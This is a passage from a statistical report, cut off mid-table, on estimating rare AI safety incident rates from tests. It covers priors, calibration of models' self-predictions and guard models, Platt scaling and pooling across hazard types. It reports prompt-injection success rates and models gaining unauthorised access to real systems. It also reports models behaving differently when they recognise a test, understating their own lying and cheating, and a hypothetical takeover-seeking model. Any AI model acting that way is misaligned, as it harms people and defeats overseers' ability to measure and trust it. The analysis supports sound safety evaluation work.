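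The expected number of incidents in the next 200 cases is 0.99 whether the rate is treated as uncertain or fixed at 0.495%. Including the uncertainty lowers the chance of any incident, so the average number of incidents when some do occur must be higher. The chance of five or more is 3.0% with the uncertainty included and about 0.3% with the fixed rate. A developer who uses only the average rate therefore overstates the chance of at least one incident and understates the chance of five or more by a factor of about nine.

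Tuyl and colleagues also point out that it is a mistake to extend the rule of three by treating 3 as a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a future series. Under the uniform prior, a second run of 200 has a 6.1% chance of more than three incidents, so a 95% limit would have to be 4.

When the evaluation does find incidents, the same method applies.

| Incidents in 200 | Raw rate | Laplace's rule | 95% upper bound | Chance of an incident in 200 more |
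|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50% | 1.49% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.99% | 2.35% | 75% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.49% | 3.11% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.98% | 3.83% | 94% |

The last column uses the uniform prior. For the developer with 2 incidents in 200 transcripts, Laplace's rule raises the estimate by half, but the upper bound is three times the raw rate, so the effect of smoothing is small compared with the remaining uncertainty.

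Over a long enough future, the prior determines the prediction. After 200 clean tests, the chance of at least one incident in a million conversations is 99.98% under the uniform prior and 98.6% under Jeffreys. Neither prior gives any probability to a rate of exactly zero. Harold Jeffreys also proposed a prior that does. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) discusses its use in certifying products. In one version, a quarter of the probability goes to a rate of exactly zero, a quarter to a rate of exactly one, and the rest is uniform. After n clean tests, the probability that no incident will ever happen is (n+1)/(n+3), or 99% for 200 tests. The chance of an incident in the next 200 cases is then 0.5%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior.

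An incident rate of exactly zero is hard to defend for a language model, because it samples its words at random and receives requests nobody has tried. A rate of zero may make sense for a mechanical part that either has a design flaw or does not.

### A clean count for Claude Opus 4.6

VentureBeat reported a real count of 0 successful attacks in 200 attempts, taken from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model will read. The model was tested in a constrained coding environment without extra safeguards.

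If the attempts were independent, the calculations above apply here too. Laplace's rule gives a success rate of 0.50%, the Jeffreys estimate is 0.25% and the upper bound is 1.49%. The chance that at least one of the next 200 such attacks succeeds is 50% under the uniform prior and 29% under the Jeffreys prior.

Results from another setting give reason to doubt that attempts are independent. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, a breach within 200 attempts would be practically certain. Some situations must therefore be much easier to attack than others, so a failed attempt makes it more likely that the next one in the same situation will also fail.

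How much we can conclude from the clean coding result therefore depends on how many separate situations the 200 attempts covered. If they covered 200, the estimate of 0.50% is a fair application of the rule. If they all went into one situation, they count as a single trial for estimating the share of situations an attacker can breach. Laplace's rule then gives 1/3, and the 95% upper bound is 95%. Kaur makes the same distinction for attackers who learn from each failure. A hundred probes that build on one another count as one trial, and a second trial means starting again from scratch.

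In most evaluations, outcomes are partly correlated. Suppose 200 transcripts come from 20 templates with 10 variants each, and the correlation between outcomes within a template is 0.1. The standard correction that Kaur describes divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The transcripts then count as about 105 independent tests, and the rule-of-three bound is 2.8%. Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide for zero counts and recommends modelling the correlation directly. If each template's rate follows a Beta distribution, the bound is 2.1%, compared with 1.49% for independent tests.

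Published results often omit the numbers needed for these calculations. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With a result of 0%, the upper bound on the true rate is 13.9% if there were 20 cases and 0.15% if there were 2,000. Kaur found only one result in nine public documents on frontier models that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials.

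Even exact counts can be in the wrong unit. In its report on the older Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts but counted harmful cases by prompt, finding 4. Users receive responses, and we can't calculate the rate per response from a count of prompts.

### Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts

In 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to others. The raw rate is about 1 in 47,000, and Laplace's rule gives about 1 in 35,000.

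With three incidents in 141,000 cases, Laplace's estimate is still a third higher than the raw rate. When incidents are rare, the ratio of Laplace's estimate to the raw rate is about (k+1)/k, where k is the number of incidents, and the number of tests hardly affects it. The 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 1 in 18,000.

None of these figures accounts for transcripts that the scan missed. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. The agent missed a set from runs that also turned out to have internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident.

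### From tests to real use

All the predictions above also assume that future cases resemble the tests. Kaur shows that without some such assumption a clean result places no upper limit on the rate in real use. The harm may occur only with a kind of request that is rare or absent in the tests and common among users. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. (Those queries were mostly ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks.)

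Differences between testing and ordinary use can also make a test's error rate too high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its hardest safety tests contain conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It adds that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) examined an evaluation in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people after stating, wrongly, that they were simulated. UK AISI notes that if a model correctly says its environment is simulated and then misbehaves, it is harder to tell whether the model would also misbehave in deployment. It is just as hard to tell from good behaviour in a recognised test how the model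 would behave in deployment, and running 2,000 such tests instead of 200 does not make it easier.

A clean record from deployment avoids most of these problems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR would have been less confident without the weeks of public use with no major incident. Such a record can miss incidents, because nobody reads every conversation. If people notice only 1% of incidents, a million conversations without a known incident support the same upper bound on the incident rate as 10,000 fully checked tests, 0.03%.

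## How accurate are models' stated probabilities about their own safety behaviour?

Laplace's rule uses only the number of tests and the number of incidents. A developer can also ask the model how it would behave, which costs almost nothing and works even for situations that no test covers. Models predict their own refusals fairly well. They are much worse at predicting how often they will misbehave, and usually put the rate too low. (Calculations without a named source are again original.)

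### Predicting refusals

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests about sensitive topics such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. The requests ranged from safe educational questions to clearly harmful demands, and each had two paraphrases. The model first predicted whether it would refuse and gave a confidence from 1 to 5. It then responded to the same request in a new context that didn't include its prediction. Partial refusals counted as refusals.

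Gondil measures calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), here the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct predictions, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |share correct in group b − average confidence in group b|.

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 80 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and makes 20 at 60% confidence and gets 50% of them right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.06.

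| Model | Correct predictions | ECE | Correct at top confidence | Share made at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 96.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 76.3% | 79.1% |

Gondil does not explain how the study converted confidence ratings from 1 to 5 into probabilities, and the expected calibration error (ECE) depends on that conversion. The results also depend on how a refusal is defined. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy drops to 56.8%.

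GPT-5.2's confidence was slightly informative, since its error rate was about 10% at top confidence and 17% at lower confidence. Gondil takes the fact that 80% of its errors came at top confidence as a sign of overconfidence, but 87% of all its predictions were made at that level. Llama's predictions were less accurate at top confidence (76% correct) than at lower confidence (about 94%), so a reviewer who checked only its less confident predictions would be checking the most reliable ones.

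Accuracy was lower near the boundary between refusing and complying. For requests that a model usually answered but sometimes refused, accuracy ranged from 55.6% for Llama to 77.8% for Sonnet 4.5. For requests that a model refused consistently, every model was right at least 95% of the time.

Part of this drop follows from how Gondil defined the boundary. Each request has three versions, and the model refused one or two versions of each boundary request. A model that makes the same prediction for all three can therefore be right at most two times in three. GPT-5.2's 66.0% on requests it usually answered is about what it would have scored by always predicting that it would comply. Gondil also found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, but three versions can only give rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so this gap is not evidence that models are rarely inconsistent.

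The study can't show whether models predict incidents well, because refusals are common and incidents are rare. Models refused 57% of the requests Gondil labelled "likely harmful". By contrast, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* plots misbehaviour in real use on a scale from 1 to 100 cases per 100,000 turns. Even at the top rate, 0.1%, there is a 41% chance that 900 cases contain no incident.

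Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor measure when the true risk is very low. If the true risk is 0.1%, a model that states 0% for every case has an ECE of 0.001, which looks excellent. A model that states 1.8% for every case has an ECE of 0.017, the same as Sonnet 4.5's, although its estimate is 18 times the true risk.

### Predicting harmful behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested predictions that, unlike predictions of refusal, require a model to report something bad about itself. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. For each of several situations, they measured how often a model behaved that way and asked it to predict the rate.

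When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the measured rates just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The average measured rate of the other models, which requires no questions to the model, had a correlation of 0.53. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the self-reports mostly reflect general ideas about AI assistants.

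The self-reports were also too favourable. Predicted rates were 19 percentage points below the measured ones on average, and 42 points below on PropensityBench, a benchmark of safety risks in AI agents. On that benchmark, the models denied the behaviour almost every time. Asking about a generic agent removed most of the understatement. (The evaluations deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are far above those in ordinary use.)

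Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models became better at predicting that particular behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their reports partly described how they had behaved before it. A correction fitted to one version's self-reports may therefore be wrong for the next version.

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models to state their policy on 45 categories of harm, then tested them. An absolute rule to refuse every request in a category amounts to a stated 0% probability of complying. Yet on average, Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour matched its absolute rules in only 21% of tests, and GPT-4.1's in 32%. The reasoning model o4-mini reached 78%, but for 29% of the categories it gave no policy clear enough to test.

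Most of Mittal's test prompts were reworded versions of 450 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals but only 23% of the reworded versions. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, which counts any substantial answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, even if the model misunderstood the request.

Self-reports can still distinguish very harmful models from less harmful ones. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. Those fine-tuned on trivia rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 on average, compared with 0.36 for those fine-tuned on code, and the self-ratings correlated strongly with one another. A post about the work, *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, adds that the self-reports tracked independently measured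 behaviour. It also warns that the fine-tuning may have taught the models to describe themselves as harmful as well as to behave harmfully, without introspection. A score can be calibrated whatever its source, as long as it rises with the risk. But distinguishing a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01% is much harder than distinguishing a very harmful model from a less harmful one.

### Reports after the fact

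A model can also report a violation after it has answered. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate report on whether its answer followed the instructions. During training, the report earned reward only for honesty, and admitting a violation did not lower the reward for the answer.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show what share of its violations the model failed to confess. That would be 9% if the model broke its instructions in half the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

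False confessions matter more when violations are rare. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a violation, and it confesses to all of those but also confesses falsely after 17.5% of the others. Only 5.5% of its confessions would be true. A developer could still use the confessions, like the judge's flags in the example of 200 transcripts, but would need labelled cases to learn that a confession means a 5.5% risk.

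### Guard models

Many developers rely on a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. Several made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence but were wrong too often to justify that confidence. Even the best-calibrated models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses.

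The errors also varied with the model that wrote the response. The guard model Llama-Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. Liu and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on one benchmark and applied it to the others. On responses, this lowered Llama-Guard's average ECE from 22.7% to 19.4% but raised that of another guard model, MD-Judge, from 11.4% to 14.5%.

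In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues found a fault that recalibration can't fix. They replaced the response with a single space and asked three versions of Llama-Guard to judge it. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% after safe prompts and between 16% and 29% after unsafe ones. The score for a response therefore partly measures the danger of the prompt.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard model, LLaDA-Guard, to reduce such shortcuts. It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once under the label "safe" and once under "unsafe". The difference between the two log-likelihoods gives the log-odds that the text is unsafe. LLaDA-Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, another guard model.

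The conversion to log-odds assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so the resulting probabilities need the same base-rate correction as those from a set enriched to contain equal numbers of both.

An overconfident judge can look well calibrated on easy cases. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found that the written confidence of one judge, J1 Llama 8B, had an expected calibration error of 0.263 on a hard benchmark and 0.007 on an easier one. They explain that high confidence seems justified when a judge is nearly always right. The same problem arises in a safety evaluation with few incidents, where a judge can be nearly always right by calling every transcript safe.

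### Sixteen continuations

ProbGuard estimates risk while a model is still writing its response, using the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. Huang and colleagues trained it on the share of 16 sampled continuations that were unsafe. The next table compares ProbGuard with other methods after the first ten tokens of a response. Each figure is an average over nine combinations of model and dataset, calculated from the paper's results.

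| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.318 |
| The model's own confidence, in words | 0.196 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.192 |
| Qwen3Guard-stream | 0.131 |
| ProbGuard | 0.037 |

The model's own stated confidence did about as well as Qwen3Guard and better than Llama-Guard3, but its ECE varied widely, from 0.054 to 0.375. The comparison puts ordinary guard models at a disadvantage, because they were trained to judge existing text rather than predict what might follow. It also favours ProbGuard, which learned from the same automated judge that supplied the test's correct answers, using prompts from the same three datasets. Even so, another method, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower ECE than ProbGuard in one of the nine settings.

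ProbGuard's training targets are unsmoothed. If none of the 16 sampled continuations is unsafe, the target is 0, whereas Laplace's rule would raise it to 1/18, or 5.6%. Smoothing may be sensible, because 16 samples give little information about a rare risk. Huang and colleagues found that estimates from 16 continuations typically differed by about 7 percentage points from those based on 128.

But smoothing each target would make the trained model worse. Suppose 1,000 similar openings each carry a 0.1% risk, and each is continued 16 times. About 16 of the 16,000 continuations would be unsafe. Nearly all the plain targets would be 0 and a few would be 1/16, but they would average 0.1%. A model trained on them with log loss would learn that average if it couldn't tell the openings apart. The smoothed targets would average 5.6%, however many openings there were, because smoothing adds one imagined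 incident to each opening's sample.

Platt's targets don't cause this problem if the developer calculates them once, from all 16,000 continuations. The targets are then 17/18 for an unsafe continuation and 1/15,986 for a safe one, and the average target across all the continuations stays at 0.1%.

The judge's mistakes have a larger effect. On one dataset, it labelled 5.8% of safe responses unsafe. If that rate also applied to the continuations, an opening with no risk would have an average target of 5.8% before smoothing. Laplace's rule would raise it to 10.7%.

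### What Platt scaling can repair

Platt scaling can correct stated risks that are consistently too high or too low. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested it on the stated confidence of 11 small models. One model, Gemma3-1B, was highly confident but answered 25.5% of science questions correctly. A Platt curve fitted to 200 other questions cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.687 to 0.030.

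Calibration didn't make the model's confidence useful for finding wrong answers. Shen measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and Gemma3-1B scored 0.516. Shen proves that applying a strictly increasing curve to the confidences cannot change AUROC. The calibrated model could therefore give accurate odds of about one in four, but still not show which answers to trust.

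Temperature scaling reduced the same model's ECE only to 0.262. It multiplies the log-odds, which can move a probability closer to 50% but never across it. Platt's second parameter, B, removes this limit. This matters for incident risks whenever a judge states 60% for cases that turn out unsafe 1% of the time.

*Pinocchio* (2026) also found that about 100 labels were enough to reduce the ECE of a confidence estimator from 0.271 to 0.050 on subjects outside its training data. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling improved the calibration of seven models' stated probabilities but changed AUROC by at most 0.003. Neither positive nor negative labels are rare in tasks like these, but if incidents occurred in 1% of cases, 100 labels would include only about one incident.

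The fitted curve can also slope downwards, which reverses the order of the scores. This would happen with Llama in Gondil's study, where its confidence was lower for correct predictions. The reversal would help if the pattern were real, but with two incidents in the calibration set, one odd score can determine the slope's direction. A developer should therefore be suspicious of a curve that reverses the judge's ranking.

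Fitting a single curve also assumes that a model's bias is the same across all kinds of tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If a model understates its risk tenfold in agent tasks and overstates it tenfold in ordinary chat, a curve fitted to both can leave both estimates wrong. A correction from another field may even shift estimates in the wrong direction, since models that forecast world events tend to hedge towards 50%, as *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes.

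Platt scaling helps least with the blanket denials that Blandfort and Pawar found. If a model states 0% for every situation, the developer has to replace the zeros with a small number, because zero has infinite log-odds. The curve then gives every situation the same risk, the average in the calibration set. The developer needs a different score to find out which situations are dangerous. One candidate is the output of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that probes can sometimes predict how a model will behave before it produces any tokens.

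### When tests and real use differ

Fitting a curve to test results cannot correct for a model that behaves differently outside the tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), leaves out the full results of scenarios meant to tempt the model into blackmail and other crimes. The model often wrote that it recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative. Blandfort and Pawar also warn that very low rates of bad behaviour in their strongest models could mean the models had recognised the evaluation.

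The model's self-reports may not reveal the difference either, even if they are sincere. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?*, a speculative forum essay, describes a hypothetical model that behaves well as an assistant but would try to take over once it had the chance. While still an assistant, the model might be unable to predict this.

Suppose a model causes incidents in 0.1% of tests and 1% of real conversations. After 200 tests with no incidents, Platt's targets give a risk of 0.495%, which is closer to the real rate than the test rate is, but only because the sample is small. After 20,000 tests with 20 incidents, the average estimate is 0.1005%, which is barely above the test rate and about a tenth of the real rate.

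### Few labels and overconfident reports

Platt's smoothed targets compensate for a shortage of labels, but they can't show whether a model's stated probabilities are overconfident, because they depend only on the numbers of unsafe and safe cases.

With Platt's smoothed targets, calibrating on 200 transcripts without incidents gives every case a risk of 0.495%, whatever the model stated. If one model stated 0.01% for each transcript and another stated 20%, calibration would raise the first estimate almost fiftyfold and lower the second fortyfold, even though the absence of incidents is no evidence that the first model was overconfident.

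Enough labels will reveal and correct real overconfidence, and by then Platt's smoothing has almost no effect. If a model states a 0.1% probability of unsafe behaviour for each of 20,000 transcripts and 200 of them are unsafe, the plain labels raise the estimate to 1%. Platt's targets add only about 0.01 of an incident to the total of 200.

### Smoothing more than once

Smoothing can build up when developers train one model on another's probabilities. In the example of 200 transcripts, Platt's targets gave 37.75% for the flagged transcripts and 0.5% for the others. Suppose a developer trains a new monitor to reproduce these probabilities, then smooths its outputs in the same way because the original data contained only two incidents. Each probability again moves 25.5% of the way towards the crossover rate of 1.96%.

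| Times smoothed | 4 flagged | 196 unflagged | Implied incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 37.75% | 0.50% | 2.49 |
| 2 | 28.6% | 0.87% | 2.86 |
| 3 | 21.8% | 1.15% | 3.13 |
| Without end | 1.96% | 1.96% | 3.92 |

The second round of smoothing adds no information. It corrects again for the same shortage of incidents, and if the developer kept repeating it, the flagged and unflagged transcripts would end up with the same estimated risk.

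The developer can prevent this build-up by labelling new transcripts and fitting Platt's curve to the monitor's scores, because the new labels then determine the estimated level of risk. If the monitor can give only two scores, the earlier smoothing has no effect, because the curve can match the average new target at each score, whatever the two scores are.

With many possible scores, the earlier smoothing can still permanently obscure differences between low risks. It turns risks of 0.001% and 0.1% into 0.501% and 0.57%, which shrinks the gap between their log-odds from 4.6 to 0.14. A little noise in the monitor's output can then reverse their order, and no rising curve will restore it. A developer who plans to train another model on calibrated probabilities should keep the plain labels and the incident counts. The next developer can then use the counts in the inversion formula to undo the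 smoothing for separate groups, or use the labels to fit a new curve.

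## How should smoothed estimates be combined across hazards, judges and forecasters?

Smoothing also builds up when a developer splits one evaluation into parts and smooths each part. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without an incident, and the tests cover 50 types of hazard, such as fraud or self-harm, with 20 tests each. Laplace's rule gives each type a rate of 1/22, or 4.5%, so the average across the types is also 4.5%. If the developer pools all the tests first, the same rule gives 1/1,002, or 0.1%. (As before, calculations without a named source are original.)

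### How finely to divide the hazards

Laplace's rule adds one imagined incident each time the developer applies it, as with ProbGuard's sampled continuations. The 50 separate estimates therefore include 50 imagined incidents in total, while the pooled estimate includes one. With N clean tests divided equally among m types, the average estimate is m/(N + 2m).

| Types | Tests per type | Average estimate | Incidents predicted in 1,000 more cases |
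|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.98% | 10 |
| 50 | 20 | 4.5% | 45 |
| 200 | 5 | 14.3% | 143 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 33.3% | 333 |

The model and its test results are the same in every row, so a developer could lower the reported risk by merging categories, and a critic could raise it by splitting them. The Jeffreys estimate has the same problem, giving 0.05% when the tests are pooled and 2.4% when they are split into 50 types.

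Fifty independent uniform priors also imply something nobody believes, that the average of the 50 rates is almost certainly close to 50%, with a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points. Under these priors, each type has a 1 in 21 chance of passing all 20 of its tests, so the chance of a completely clean record is about 1 in 10^66, compared with 1 in 1,001 under a single uniform prior on the overall rate. A developer who started with the 50 separate priors should take a clean record as a sign that they were wrong.

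Reliability engineers have known this problem since the 1990s as the "Bayesian anomaly". Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, describes a system that fails if either of its two components fails. In ten tests, the first component fails once and the second never does. With a uniform prior on each component, the average estimate of the system's failure probability is 23.6%. With a uniform prior on the whole system, it is 16.7%, although the tests are the same. Guarro concludes that an assessor can't claim complete ignorance about the components and the system at the same time, because a prior on one implies a prior on the other. Deriving the system's prior from the two component priors removes nearly all of the difference, giving 23.9%. (The small remaining gap arises because the system's record doesn't show which component failed.)

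Guarro recommends starting at the level where the assessor knows most. For a large US launch vehicle, engineers can defend a failure probability between 1% and 10% per mission, but they know much less about a single valve under launch conditions. Predictions built up from component data have underestimated launch vehicles' failure rates, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The assessor can instead start with a prior for the whole vehicle and choose component priors that reproduce it. Many sets of component priors would fit, so the assessor needs further assumptions, such as equal average risks across components.

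For AI hazards, the simplest version is to split one imagined incident and one imagined safe case evenly among all the types. With 50 types, a type with no incidents in 20 tests gets (0 + 0.02)/(20 + 0.04), or 0.1%, and this estimate stays the same however finely the developer divides the tests. But this only fixes the arithmetic. As a prior, it implies that about half the types will fail almost every test. It also doesn't use one type's results to estimate the risk of another. If one type has an incident in its 20 tests, its estimate rises to 5.1% and the other 49 stay at 0.1%.

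### What pooling hides

Suppose one of the 50 types has a true rate of 5% and the others never produce an incident. There is a 36% chance (0.95 to the 20th power) that the bad type's 20 tests produce no incident, which would leave the whole evaluation clean. The pooled estimate of 0.1% happens to equal the true average across the types, but it is 50 times too low for the bad one. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident, the developer would need 59 tests of that type, or 2,950 tests if every type gets the same number.

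The average also depends on how people use the system. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a system's overall reliability as the average over subdomains, weighted by how often people use each one. If the bad type makes up 2% of real requests, the overall incident rate is 0.1%. If attackers discover it and its share grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to 2%, even though the model hasn't changed.

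Failures tend to be concentrated in a small subset of prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three responses for each combination of prompt and model, and 81.7% of the combinations showed no failure. Because the failures came from so few prompts, the averages for whole categories looked safe.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates a model's pass rate on its worst prompt as well as its average pass rate. On JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, it found a 90% probability that there is at least one prompt the model handles safely less than 2% of the time. An attacker who repeated that prompt would almost always succeed, whatever the average pass rate.

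Pooling can give a misleading upper bound too. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* used an AI judge to check three types of automatically generated question. The researchers reviewed 50 approved groups of each type and found no errors. The 95% upper bound on the judge's error rate is 5.82% for each type, or 1.98% for all 150 groups together. The paper notes that the lower figure assumes the three types are equally common. In its test set, the judge approved 1,580 groups of one type and only 369 of another. If 5.82% of the most common type were wrong and the others contained no errors, the overall error rate would be 2.6%, above the pooled bound.

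*Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* describes how engineers must therefore choose between a cheap analysis of the whole system, which may mislead, and a more accurate analysis of every component, which may cost too much.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise in which each type has its own rate, but the estimate for each type also uses the results from the others. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes a way to decide when an evaluation has enough data, recommends it because some test items are harder than others and full pooling ignores this. In a simple version, the types' rates follow a Beta distribution with mean μ and strength s, where s is the sum of its two parameters. A type with k incidents in n tests then gets the estimate

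(k + sμ)/(n + s).

This is a weighted average of the type's raw rate and the shared mean. It equals the raw rate when s is zero and approaches the shared mean as s grows. The developer estimates μ and s from all the types together.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, applies the same idea to Platt scaling. Murphy's system forecasts world events on ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes its questions from nine sources, including prediction markets and economic databases. A separate Platt curve for each source would leave little data for some of them, and a single curve would ignore differences between them. Hierarchical Platt scaling gives all sources the same slope a and intercept b, and adds an offset δ for each source:

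calibrated log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b + δ.

The fit minimises the log loss plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared offsets, with λ set to 1. A source therefore gets a large offset only if its data support one strongly enough to outweigh the penalty.

For example, suppose the 1,000 tests contain only five incidents, three in one hazard type and one in each of two others. Every test has the same stated probability, so only the offsets can distinguish the types. The table uses s = 20 for the Beta version and Murphy's λ = 1 for the Platt version, with plain labels and the log loss summed over all tests.

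| Incidents in 20 tests | Types | Raw rate | Laplace's rule per type | Partial pooling, Beta | Hierarchical Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 0% | 4.5% | 0.25% | 0.46% |
| 1 | 2 | 5% | 9.1% | 2.75% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 1 | 15% | 18.2% | 7.75% | 1.8% |
| Average | 50 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Both kinds of partial pooling keep the average at the observed 0.5%, whereas applying Laplace's rule to each type raises it tenfold. Their estimates for the worst type differ because Murphy's penalty is very strong when incidents are rare. At the best fit with λ = 1, each type's offset is half the difference between its observed and fitted numbers of incidents. For a type with three incidents, the offset is therefore below 1.5, so it multiplies the shared odds by at most 4.5.

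Reducing λ to 0.1 would raise the estimate for the worst type from 1.8% to about 11%. Murphy found that accuracy on ForecastBench depended little on λ within a factor of ten, but outcomes there are much less one-sided than in this example, so a developer would need to check the setting before using it on incident data.

The strength s is also uncertain. A value of about 14 fits the five incidents best, but any value between 4 and 70 makes the results at least a third as probable as 14 does. As s rises from 4 to 70, the estimate for the worst type falls from 12.6% to 3.7%. The five incidents suggest that the types differ, but they are too few to show by how much.

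There is also little evidence yet that the hierarchical version improves forecasts. Murphy found no statistically clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the Brier Index, a 0-to-100 score, by 0.72 points, and the hierarchical version raised it by 0.98. Murphy warns that the calibration results may be optimistic, because forecasts of the same question for other dates could remain in the training data.

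With no incidents, neither method can determine the overall level of risk from the data. Murphy's penalty applies only to the offsets, so every estimate goes to zero, as in an ordinary Platt fit with plain labels. A single prior on the shared level fixes this. For example, Platt's target for all 1,000 clean tests together is 1/1,002, and a fit to that target gives every type an estimate of 0.1%.

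In the Beta version with s = 20, a uniform prior on the shared mean gives each tested type an estimate of 0.07% and an untested type 0.14%. The untested type's estimate is higher because types can differ and each tested type has passed 20 tests. But the bad type from the earlier example would also get 0.07% after passing its tests, the same as the 49 safe types, because the counts can't distinguish it from them.

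Identifying such a type takes more tests or other information. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using a first round of tests to learn which kinds of prompt tend to fail, then running the remaining tests on the clean prompts that most resemble them.

### Averaging several judges

A developer may also have several estimates of the same risk. Suppose five AI judges read a new transcript, and the developer has calibrated each judge separately with Platt's targets on the same 200 transcripts, 2 of them unsafe. As before, an unflagged transcript gets a risk of 0.5%. If no judge flags the new transcript, all five estimates are 0.5%, and so is their average. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so the result can't fall below the smoothing floor even when all the judges agree, whether the developer averages probabilities or log-odds.

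*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) points out that averaging log-odds gives the same result as taking the geometric mean of the judges' probabilities of "unsafe", doing the same for "safe", and rescaling the two means to add up to 1. Averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities differ most when one judge's risk estimate is high and another's is low. In the next table, one judge gives a risk of 20% and the other's estimate varies.

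| Other judge's estimate | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
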